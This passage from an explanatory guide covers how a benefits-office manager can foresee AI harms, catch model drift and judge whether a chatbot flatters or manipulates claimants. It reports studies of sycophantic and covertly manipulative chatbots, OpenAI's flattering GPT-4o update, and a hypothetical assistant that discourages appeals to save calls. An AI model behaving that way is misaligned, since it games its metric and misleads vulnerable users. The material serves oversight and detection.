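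A more serious limitation for alignment failures is that the tool's user chooses the misbehaviours, which in these trials were all forms of wrong prediction. An owner who has never heard of specification gaming will not list it, and the tool will then write hundreds of scenes without it. Someone who knew to include it could easily add "the system raises its score without helping". Distribution shift may be difficult in another way, because it causes the same error repeatedly. When the researchers described an error as repeated instead of isolated, the types of harm did not change significantly, perhaps because the wording of the scenes barely changed.

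*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2024) compared the possible harms described by two models trained on harms reported in the news with those described by GPT-4 and another model without that training. The smaller news-trained model's descriptions were about the same quality as GPT-4's. Both models without news training missed some categories of harm that the news-trained models identified.

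The comparison favoured the news-trained models, because the researchers took their categories from the same collection of news. They also asked the other two models for only one harm at a time, which encourages an obvious answer. All four models are now several generations old, so the harms they missed are little guide to what a current model would miss. But the news also leaves out harms. Only 17,590 of the 91,930 articles about AI mentioned one, and a benefits assistant that quietly discourages appeals while its ratings rise is unlikely to be reported.

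### Why a longer list is not a better forecast

Suppose ten things will go wrong in the benefits office during the assistant's first year. The owner lists 20 possible harms, and four of them come true. A language model lists 800, about as many as AHA! produced for each system, and nine of them come true. The model's list covers 90% of the failures, compared with 40% for the owner's, but only about 1% of its entries come true, compared with 20% of the owner's.

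At two minutes each, she would need nearly 27 hours to read the 800 entries. If she has the staff to monitor 20 of them and picks those at random, she has about a 20% chance of including one that comes true. To match her own list, she would have to include four that do. The generated list is more useful than hers only if she can recognise the likely entries, so her task is now to review possible harms rather than think of them. Several of the professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed worried about this.

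An owner may be better at reviewing a list of possible harms than at writing one. People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have come up with, as the nine professionals did, and the owner knows which entries fit her claimants. But the professionals judged only whether each harm was sensible. Most of the sensible harms on a list may never occur, and nobody tested whether reviewers could pick out the ones that would.

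Buçinca and colleagues sorted their 4,113 examples into just over 50 types, such as "unfair treatment" and "loss of privacy". An owner could read 50 headings in a few minutes, but headings this general are as unhelpful as "the AI may be inaccurate". To find a specific problem, such as claimants who share a phone being able to see each other's chats, she would have to read the entries under a heading.

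A long list of possible harms can mislead the people a system owner reports to. One interviewee imagined telling an executive that a system had 700 possible legal consequences, to win a bigger budget for the legal team. The money might be well spent, but the number would mostly reflect how many scenes the tool had written. A safer system with the same number of scenes might have produced just as many possible consequences.

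The professionals disagreed about when to use such a tool. Some thought it would help teams with no training to get started, while others feared that people would copy its answers into the form. Buçinca and colleagues recommend using it mainly as a second check. This seems right for a system owner, because a list she writes first shows what she knows about the service without the tool's influence. She can then check the generated list for affected groups and misbehaviours she left out.

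### Imagining that the project has already failed

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed, and each member writes down why before they compare answers. The psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in 2007 that imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it.

The original experiments, which Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989 as *Back to the Future*, support a weaker claim. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, for an outcome described as certain than for one described as only possible. Whether the outcome lay in the past or the future made little difference by itself. The researchers did not check whether the reasons proved correct. A premortem should therefore give an owner a longer and more specific list, but she will still have to decide which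 entries to take seriously.

The wording of the imagined failure probably matters too. If the owner tells her staff that "the assistant has failed", they are likely to think of crashes, wrong answers and angry headlines, but an alignment failure can look like a success. She could instead tell them that it is next December, ratings have risen all year, phone calls are down by a third, and half as many people have appealed as in the year before, then ask what happened. This version describes the good figures as well as the harm, so the staff have to explain how both could be true. It is untested, and the owner must already know that a measure can improve while the service gets worse.

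### Lived experience and technical expertise

Many advocates of public participation argue that affected people and front-line staff foresee harms that technical experts miss. One reason to believe them is that the consequences of a failure depend heavily on where it happens. Li and colleagues presented participants with two failures of common sense, the missing African country and a "nut-free" recipe that contained nuts. Participants associated the first with wasted time and false beliefs, and the second with injury. Across the scenarios, people tended to name the same consequences whether or not the researchers had told them what went wrong. They inferred these consequences from the situation, which a caseworker or a claimant knows best.

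Technical experts also have a poor record when they list possible harms on their own. In 2020, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to discuss the effects of their work on society, and the resulting statements varied widely in quality, according to research that Deng and colleagues summarise. De Miguel Velazquez reports from her earlier work that 69% of real-world AI harms arose in interactions between people and AI, while fewer than 10% of safety evaluations covered such harms in 2024. Front-line staff see many of these interactions, which the engineers who built the system may never see.

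The AHA! interviews offer limited support for the same argument. Crowd workers helped produce harms that surprised the professionals, but the professionals saw the crowd's examples and GPT-3's together, so some of the surprises may have come from the model. It is also unclear whether the crowd workers were affected people, since only 15% of those who answered the question believed that an AI system had ever harmed them.

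People who rely on their own experience will also predictably miss some failures, such as those that do not show in a chatbot's answers. In the survey by Li and colleagues, people who did not use generative AI raised the improper collection of data more often than users did, and this concern may be why some of them avoid the technology. A claimant who gives up her appeal after a discouraging chat may never suspect the assistant, and she cannot see that hundreds of others have done the same. Caseworkers might notice the fall in appeals but have no reason to connect it with a target for reducing phone calls. Long experience can also make a harmful practice seem normal, as when hospitals whose staff knew about unequal access to care bought an algorithm that predicted costs.

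The disagreement is partly about whether it is harder to predict who would suffer and how, or what the system might do to cause it. People who know the service are better placed to answer the first question, and people who know machine learning the second. A proper test would ask owners, claimants, caseworkers and engineers to make separate lists for the same system, then compare each list with a year of failures. These studies did not do that, so the usual advice to include everyone is based more on this reasoning than on measurements of how well each group predicts failures. Some Dutch public bodies already bring such people together in group assessments.

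In the benefits office, a caseworker might say that claimants abandon appeals when they have to explain their situation twice. An engineer might say that a model rewarded for saving calls can learn to keep asking questions. Together they could write: "The assistant may wear down people who want to appeal, because each one who gives up saves a call. Compare the appeal rate among people who used the chat with the rate among similar people who phoned." The owner could give this description to an analyst before the system goes live.

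## Foreseeing and noticing changed conditions

A list of possible harms describes the service as it was when the owner wrote it. Rules, claimants and software then change, and a model that did well in its first tests may do worse even if nobody has altered it. If the vendor built the system with another city's data, conditions can differ from those it was built for as early as the first day. How well the owner can foresee and plan for such a change, or notice its effects once the system is running, depends on what has changed.

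### Four kinds of change

The people or the inputs may change, which specialists call covariate shift. The warehouse workers who took up delivery work are one example, and a new claim form that asks for weekly instead of monthly rent would be another. The owner often knows of such changes before they could appear in any data, because she read about the closure or approved the form. She is less likely to hear that a bank has altered the statements that claimants upload. An analyst can detect that change by comparing this month's inputs with last year's, without knowing which claims were overpaid.

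The outcome the model predicts may become rarer or more common. For example, if the city decides to ignore small amounts of casual income, fewer claims will count as overpaid. The owner will know about the rule months ahead, but she may not realise that it affects the model. She will also need counts to learn how far overpayments have fallen.

The link between an input and the outcome may also change, which specialists call concept drift. Suppose a late payslip used to be a good sign of unreported earnings. Then employers start sending wage records straight to the office, and a late payslip means very little. The payslips look the same as before, so comparing new inputs with old ones would not reveal the change. The owner could guess what has happened if she knew the model used payslips, but she would need reviewed claims to confirm it.

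Finally, the vendor may replace the model, or change the software around it, without telling customers. Strictly speaking, this changes the system rather than its conditions, but it still makes the owner's old test results out of date. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that worsened Claude Code, its programming assistant. Willison (2026), discussing the company's own account, notes that the models did not cause the problems. A customer who checked only which model was running would therefore have missed the changes. One change was supposed to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again at every turn and made the assistant forgetful. Another limited the assistant to 25 words between uses of its tools, according to LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026), and Anthropic reversed it four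 days later.

An owner can't foresee an update like this from knowing the service, but she can keep 100 old claims with their scores and ask the vendor to rerun them through the model every month. If the scores change, somebody has changed something. For the chat assistant, she could keep 50 standard questions, but its wording varies between runs, so a caseworker would have to judge whether the answers had got worse.

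### A rule change in the benefits office

Suppose the casual-income rule cuts the share of overpaid claims from 5% to 2%. The flagging model still catches 60% of overpaid claims, and it still flags 2,800 in every 38,000 correct ones. Of 40,000 claims, 800 are now overpaid and 39,200 are correct, so the model flags

0.6 × 800 = 480 overpaid claims

39,200 × 2,800 / 38,000 ≈ 2,888 correct claims

Total flags fall from 4,000 to about 3,370 a year, or from 333 to 281 a month, which a manager could easily put down to a quiet season. Meanwhile precision falls from 30% to about 14%, so caseworkers need seven reviews to find an overpayment instead of three or four. A 60% fall in correct flags takes only 16% off the total because seven in ten flags were false alarms to begin with, and the number of false alarms hardly changes. Overall accuracy, the share of all claims that the model sorts correctly,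 is even more misleading than the number of flags. It rises from 91% to 92% because the model is better at recognising correct claims than overpayments, and there are now more correct claims.

Fifty reviewed flags are usually enough to reveal the change. About 15 of the 50 would have been right before the new rule, and about 7 afterwards. If the owner investigates whenever 10 or fewer are right, she will catch this change about 91% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 8% of samples when nothing has changed. A sample of 10 is too small, because she would expect three correct flags before the change and one or two after. Investigating at one or none would catch the change only 57% of the time, with false alarms in 15% of samples.

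The model produces 50 flags in less than a week. The owner should choose the flags at random or in order of arrival, because the reviews that finish first may be the easy ones where nothing was wrong.

These reviews show that precision has fallen, but not why. The last column of the table describes a different problem, in which overpayments are as common as ever but the model has become worse at finding them.

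| | Before | After the rule change | No rule change, worse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 2,000 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Overpaid and flagged | 1,200 | 480 | 480 |
| Correct but flagged | 2,800 | 2,888 | 2,888 |
| Precision | 30% | 14% | 14% |
| Share of overpaid claims caught | 60% | 60% | 24% |
| Overpaid claims missed | 800 | 320 | 1,520 |
| Overpayments expected in 450 random unflagged claims | 10 | 4 | 19 |

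The office's review records would show the same number of flags and the same 480 overpayments in both cases. Caseworkers investigate only flagged claims, so their files would not show the 320 or 1,520 overpayments the model missed. Knowing about the new rule could even mislead the owner, since she might attribute a fall in precision entirely to the rule when the model partly caused it.

Reviewing 450 random unflagged claims would separate the two cases, but that is well over a month of the office's usual review work. She might do it once a year and after any big change. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests the same remedy for software that clears X-rays without a radiologist, with radiologists reading a random selection of the images the software called normal. The paper argues that waiting for reports of harm would probably not be enough, because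 people report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

### Falling precision in real systems

Something very similar happened at the US Veterans Health Administration. Its Care Assessment Needs score ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated the scores for 2016 to 2020 and compared them with what happened to the patients. The share who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, that share fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false alarms. The score still identified about 48% of the veterans who went into hospital or died, and it classified 89.9% of all veterans correctly in both 2016 and 2020.

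The number of flags did not help here because the score is a percentile rank, so the top tenth always contains a tenth of the veterans, however healthy they are. Several of the agency's offices used another measure, the share of high-risk veterans who received a palliative care visit, but it also barely changed, staying between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Over the same period, the share of false alarms among the high-risk veterans who received those visits rose from 61.2% to 69.1%.

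Most of this drift came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Kolla and colleagues found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, so a model can stay reliable for years. One study found that 91% of its 128 model-dataset pairs got worse over time, but *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading that figure as the share of pathology tools that will degrade.

Hospital staff in 2020 knew that conditions had changed, but finding out which inputs were causing the model's drift was much harder. Kolla and colleagues identified 19 inputs that had shifted markedly, including telehealth use and hospital admissions, but retraining the model without the suspect inputs did not reduce the drift.

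A British housing-benefit model is closer to the office example. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that two out of three high-risk cases in the model's pilot were receiving the wrong amount. The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports from official figures that about two-thirds of the claims flagged over three years of real use were legitimate. Precision was therefore about half its level in the pilot. The claims may have changed, or the pilot may have been unrepresentative. In either case, an owner could have seen the shortfall by comparing the first few hundred reviews with the pilot.

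### A sepsis model away from its test sites

Epic, which supplies patient-record software to about half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong tested the model on the university's own patients and got 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering about 920,000 cases and got 0.65.

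*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests varied widely around that average, from 0.47 to 0.83. Some hospitals therefore had a model as good as the vendor described, and at least one had a model that was worse than guessing. A hospital could not tell from the vendor's figures which it had.

Differences between hospitals explain only part of the shortfall. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) also points to the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so an alert based on that order may come too late to be useful. A ward manager could have raised this objection without any statistics if she had seen the list of inputs.

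She could not have worked out the model's local precision in the same way. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, after each had tuned the model to its own past patients. It did better than the first version everywhere, with areas under the curve from 0.82 to 0.92. But at thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest precision, 13%, although sepsis was more than twice as common there as at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where precision was 20%. Someone who knew only how common sepsis was would have expected higher precision at Michigan. The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed, from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

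### How many hospitals test on their own patients

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the most recent national figures on local testing, based on 2024 survey answers from 1,587 US hospitals that used predictive AI.

| | Any models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
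| Tested for bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

Very few hospitals reported doing no testing. Most of those that didn't report testing did not know whether they tested, even though the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. The answers also don't show how good the tests were, and a hospital that checked one model once could be counted in the 82%. Earlier figures look lower partly because of how researchers counted. In a University of Minnesota summary of the 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy, which is close to the 63% that Chang and colleagues report for all or most models that year. Their figure rises to 80% when hospitals that tested only some models are included.

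A newer survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026), found that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, but it gives no figures on local testing. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey: Health System AI Validation Methods Vary Widely* reports that 92% of 25 health-system executives said their organisations evaluated bought-in AI before using it. Only 11 had somewhere to test it, and some said that testing was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform. The sample is too small for the percentages to be reliable, but an owner of a bought-in system is likely to have the same difficulty with testing.

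Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals that build their own models test them more often than those that buy them, probably because building and testing need the same skills. System owners usually buy their models. They are also often formally responsible for evaluating them. 60% of hospitals told Chang and colleagues that department leaders were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, compared with 41% that named IT staff. Some hospitals do not know who developed their models, so they do not know whom to ask about an update. The share unsure of the developer rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, though a jump that large in one year may partly reflect a change in how hospitals answered the survey.

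*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift while the organisations using a product monitor its safety in daily work. This division of work would suit a non-specialist owner, but she can't assume that the developer is doing its part. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after launch.

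### Whether staff notice before the statistics show it

People who know a service sometimes claim that they notice a shift before any metric moves. They can certainly know about its cause first. The benefits manager hears of a new rule before anyone has made a claim under it, when statistics on past claims can't warn of the change. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* notes that knowing about a coming change helps a team prepare the model for it.

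Staff can also help explain an alarm. For *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, ten of them specialists in clinical information systems. One said that predictions always drift, partly with the seasons and even between Monday and Friday. A manager who knows how school closures affect claims can save an analyst a week of looking for a fault.

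Staff will find it harder to notice that the model itself has got worse. Claude Code users did notice, and they complained for six weeks before Anthropic published an explanation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). But they described very different symptoms, because each change affected different users at different times, and LeadDev reports that users assumed the problem was their own. Programmers can also often run the code and see that it fails, whereas a claimant who gets a slightly worse answer about an appeal may never find out.

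Errors in a number that staff use every day are probably easier to notice. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated what would have happened if a children's emergency department had never updated its model. The area under the curve fell from 0.852 to 0.799 between 2019 and 2024, which might not alarm anyone, but the average daily error in the predicted number of beds needed rose from 2.7 to 10.6, which a bed manager would surely notice. In another simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, the area under the curve rose slightly while the bed forecasts got worse. Neither simulation tested whether real managers would have spoken up.

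Owens and colleagues heard of clinical staff who noticed a tool behaving differently and told its developers. But nearly all the failures their interviewees described were discovered by chance or through improvised checks. In one hospital, a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher remarked that the data made no sense. This was not an AI failure, but AI models could have used the wrong results as input. Another interviewee imagined a tool that worked badly for middle-aged Muslim women. One nurse might see a case and another might see one a few months later, and each would think hers was a one-off.

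Simple arithmetic supports that worry. At the start of the period that Kolla and colleagues studied, a nurse who followed up 50 high-risk veterans would have seen about nine go into hospital or die. At the end she would have seen about seven, and she could not have told that difference from luck. The change in the benefits office is larger. If ten caseworkers share the flags, each goes from about 10 correct flags out of 33 a month to 4 out of 28. Several would probably complain that the model had become useless, but none would see the claims it missed.

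Automated checks can find changes that front-line staff cannot see. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model to choose chronically ill patients for follow-up by nurses. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that in mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring software detected a shift in the recorded values of one blood test. A nurse working through a list of patients would hardly have noticed it. But the blood test had little influence on the model, and the paper says only that a shift in a more important input could have changed the predictions. An owner who received such an alert would still need someone to tell her whether it mattered.

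None of these studies recorded both when staff noticed a shift and when a metric revealed it in the same system, so the claim that staff notice first remains untested. It is most believable for announced changes and for large errors in figures that staff handle every day, and least believable for slow changes spread over many caseworkers, which somebody has to find by pooling their records. The benefits manager knows about the casual-income rule early, so before it takes effect she can set aside staff time to review 50 flagged and 450 unflagged claims, and agree with the vendor on what it will do if ten or fewer of the 50 flags are right.

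## Judging whether a chatbot manipulates or flatters its users

The owner can check the flagging model by having caseworkers review claims to see whether the office overpaid. The chat assistant is harder to check, because a claimant it has talked out of an appeal may still be grateful, give it five stars and come back with her next question. She may also stay longer, since offering sympathy takes more time than listing deadlines. The owner then sees ratings, return visits, length of use and calls avoided all go up.

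### Why satisfaction scores mislead

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people who wanted advice on personal matters. In the longest study, 1,364 people were given a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot talked to it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, found them more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. But they became less satisfied with their interactions with real people, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

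That is a small difference, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. Still, a form at the end of each chat would have recorded the benefits but not the downside. Return visits would probably have been just as misleading. In another of the studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often mentioned objective advice.

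Ratings also depend on what people know when they give them. In a study by Smith, Rogers and colleagues (2026), *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. The 250 who had no help in spotting the aim rated the advice 4.7 out of 7 for helpfulness straight after the chat, but rated the same advice 4.1 once the researchers had revealed the aim. An owner only collects ratings of the first kind, from users who haven't been told about any hidden aim.

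### What people notice while they are chatting

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, each with help from a different chatbot. The students knew the basics of machine learning but often had mistaken ideas about what was wrong with the programs. The sycophantic chatbot had instructions to support those ideas, while the other usually corrected them. Students achieved 49% of the possible improvement on average with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, which the researchers could not distinguish from no improvement.

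The researchers then asked whether the chatbots had differed, without hinting that they had. Twelve students had noticed no difference, seven described one chatbot as more agreeable or less willing to offer other ideas, and five mentioned other differences, such as tone or formatting. Many blamed themselves for what they had noticed. One believed the work had gone badly because of uninformed questions, and another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because nobody had asked for any.

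Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable, but thought their program had improved more with the corrective one. They noticed some of the difference in results but did not attribute it to the chatbot. Knowing about sycophancy in general did not help much either. Of the twelve students who could describe everyday chatbots that agreed too readily, eight had failed to identify sycophancy in the experiment.

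The exact proportions mean little, because the study involved only 24 students and a chatbot built to be sycophantic. But a claimant is in a similar position to the students, since she is asking about rules she does not know. She also has no second chatbot to compare with the first.

People do not seem much better at noticing other kinds of manipulation. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot. The researchers scripted ten of its 28 replies to include flattery, bias towards a brand, false claims to human experience, an unrequested topic or harmful advice. Participants could flag any reply they thought manipulative. One group had no help. Two groups had a briefing beforehand, and one of these also had to draft a manipulative message. The other two had an animated dog that barked when software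 detected possible manipulation, and one of these had to write a response to each warning before continuing.

| Help | Manipulative replies flagged | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and drafting exercise | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Live warnings | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Live warnings with a written response | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Across all five groups, people flagged only 4% of the flattering replies, and 80% of people flagged none of the ten replies. The differences between groups could be due to chance. The warned groups may also have noticed more than they flagged, since someone who has just seen a warning about a reply has little reason to flag it too. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than one person in four noticed that a chatbot was steering them towards sponsored products.

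The last column is hard to interpret because the study had no group with an honest chatbot. The researchers counted anyone who accepted an ordinary suggestion after a compliment as having complied, but nobody knows how many would have accepted it anyway. The choice of hotel is better evidence because the chatbot praised the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the participants without help chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who had live warnings they could simply dismiss.

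Smith and colleagues came closest to testing whether people can infer a hidden aim. After the chat, they asked all participants what the assistant had been trying to achieve, but they did not publish how many answered correctly. Participants without help tended to agree that the chatbot had good intentions (5.0 out of 7). They also rated its advice slightly above the midpoint for bias, so some may have been suspicious.

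The other 238 people saw a display that named the manipulative tactics in each reply and the aim behind them. Their beliefs moved 3.3 points on a 100-point scale in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 15.3 points for people without the display. This is evidence that the information helped them, but it doesn't show that they could have worked it out themselves. Even with the display, they challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages.

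### Whether a warning label is enough

A label costs little, and an owner might well list one on the assessment form as her office's way of reducing the risk. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested labels in a preregistered trial (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2026). They recruited 2,800 people and analysed results from 2,610. Each person discussed a real conflict in their life with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. One group saw no label. A second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong." The fourth group saw the same warning and a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

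A label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot, its perceived objectivity and people's wish to use it again by between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations. Even the largest of these effects is small, since a person who saw the third group's label would have lower moral trust in the chatbot than a person who saw no label about 55% of the time. The labels did not reliably change how far people thought they were in the right, or whether they meant to apologise or make amends.

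The gap between perception and influence is less clear than the paper's title suggests. The stronger labels reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 reduction in perceived objectivity. The first two figures could be due to chance, but the real reduction could also be as large as about 0.2, which is above the 0.15 that the researchers had decided beforehand would be enough to matter. The safest reading is that labels of this kind do little, and an owner who relies on one still has to check what the assistant is doing.

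Live warnings may help more because they point to a particular reply. But in AI Watchdog, people who could dismiss the warnings received about 13 each, including about four for replies with no scripted manipulation. Smith and colleagues' display relied on their chatbot's record of which tactic it was about to use, which an owner won't have. When they tried an AI classifier given only the conversation text, it hardly agreed with human reviewers. If a vendor offers the benefits office a manipulation detector, the owner should ask to see it work on her own claimants' chats.

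### Users who learn to catch flattery

Some users notice flattery and have worked out ways to detect it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user proposed bad business ideas to see whether ChatGPT would object, and it supported them all. Others compared its answers with those of other chatbots, asked the same question in different ways, or tested it on subjects they knew well. Some learned to distrust answers that opened with praise.

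These posts do not show that ordinary users are good at detecting sycophancy. The researchers found them by searching for 73 words related to it, so people who had never noticed it were unlikely to appear. People who write on a forum about ChatGPT are also more interested in the technology than most claimants are. No one checked whether the users were right, and some may have mistaken a polite, correct answer for flattery. Some users liked the agreeable tone and found it comforting in hard times, so people who notice it might not complain.

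The methods are still useful to an owner, who knows the benefit rules much better than most claimants do. She can ask the assistant, "Cash tips don't count as income, do they?" and then, in a new chat, "I have to declare cash tips, don't I?" An assistant that agrees both times is agreeing with the claimant regardless of the rules. Twenty such pairs would take her a morning, and she could repeat them after every update. They would reveal agreement with false beliefs, but she would need separate questions to test for other problems, such as a habit of discouraging appeals.

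### What OpenAI's experts sensed before a faulty update

An owner who leaves this to specialists may still end up with a sycophantic model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which many ChatGPT users had by default. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). One change had been to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

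Before OpenAI launched the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the launch process tracked sycophancy. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Some were concerned about its tone and style, but their testing did not explicitly identify sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing that risk for a while. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

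The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes growing concern among users, AI experts and former executives, and acknowledgements from OpenAI's engineers. It is not clear who noticed first. OpenAI's statement *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

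The testers did better than the ratings, but they sensed a problem without recognising what it was. A claims manager reading her assistant's chats could have the same feeling. She would find it even harder to argue against a rising satisfaction score, since OpenAI's own experts did not prevail. The testers' judgment also looks better in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how many of them had doubts, or how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they often had, their unease was a weak signal.

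A benefits office also cannot expect its users to report a problem within a weekend. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and many of them knew how the previous version behaved. Most claimants use the assistant a few times a year and never meet one another. OpenAI afterwards adopted a rule that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch even when the measurements look good. The owner can adopt a similar rule, so that one caseworker's specific concern about the assistant is enough to start a review, whatever the ratings are.

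### Reading other people's conversations

A system owner is rarely the person the assistant is flattering. She reads other people's conversations after they have ended, so she has no stake in the answers and can compare many chats. She also knows the rules the claimant was asking about, but she cannot see what he wanted and did not type, or what he did next. We therefore cannot infer much about what she would miss from the students who missed sycophancy in their own chats. None of these experiments had system owners or other non-specialists review other people's transcripts.

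The nearest evidence comes from researchers checking their own materials. In AI Watchdog, two researchers each read 150 replies without knowing which ones were scripted to be manipulative. Each identified 45 of the 51 manipulative replies and wrongly suspected only 2 of the other 99. Both had first reviewed written definitions of the five kinds of manipulation, and many of the scripted examples were blatant. Smith and colleagues made their chatbot subtler because people in an early trial had noticed the manipulation. When two of them labelled 100 of its replies, they agreed only moderately (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). They used a list of 17 tactics, which leaves more room for disagreement than AI Watchdog's five.

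Even an owner who judged replies as accurately as the first pair would have trouble if manipulation were rare. Suppose she catches 88% of manipulative replies and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, as they did. If one reply in 100 is manipulative, she would flag 88 manipulative replies and about 200 harmless ones in a sample of 10,000, so only 31% of her flags would be right. She is more likely to read 200 replies, which would include about two manipulative ones. If she instead chose chats in which a claimant mentions an appeal, and one reply in ten there was manipulative, 200 replies would include about 20 manipulative ones, and 83% of her flags would be right. She should still read a few chats at random, in case the problem is somewhere she did not think to look.

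In AI Watchdog, the researchers saw only one reply at a time, with the user's message before it. That would not be enough to find the worst fault in the conversation about the reduced payment, which was that the assistant never mentioned the Friday deadline. An owner who reads the whole chat can see what is missing because she knows what a good caseworker would have said. She can also ask easier questions than whether the assistant was manipulative, such as whether it gave the deadline, explained how to appeal, and offered any reason to appeal as well as reasons not to. Two caseworkers would probably agree on the answers more often than two researchers agree on the tactic, though nobody has tested this.

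Claimants may not expect anyone to read what they type. In a survey that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, 82% of respondents considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive. The office should therefore tell claimants that staff read a sample of conversations, and it should remove names from the sample before staff read it.

### Outcomes weeks later, and complaints

Transcripts do not show what claimants did after the chat. To find out, the owner can check the office's records a month or two later, when the deadline for an appeal has passed. Suppose that, among people whose payments were reduced, 20% of those who phone the office appeal, but only 15% of those who use the assistant do. With 400 people in each group, she would have slightly less than a 50% chance of distinguishing that difference from luck. With 1,000 in each, she would have about an 84% chance, but a small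 office might need a year to collect that many cases.

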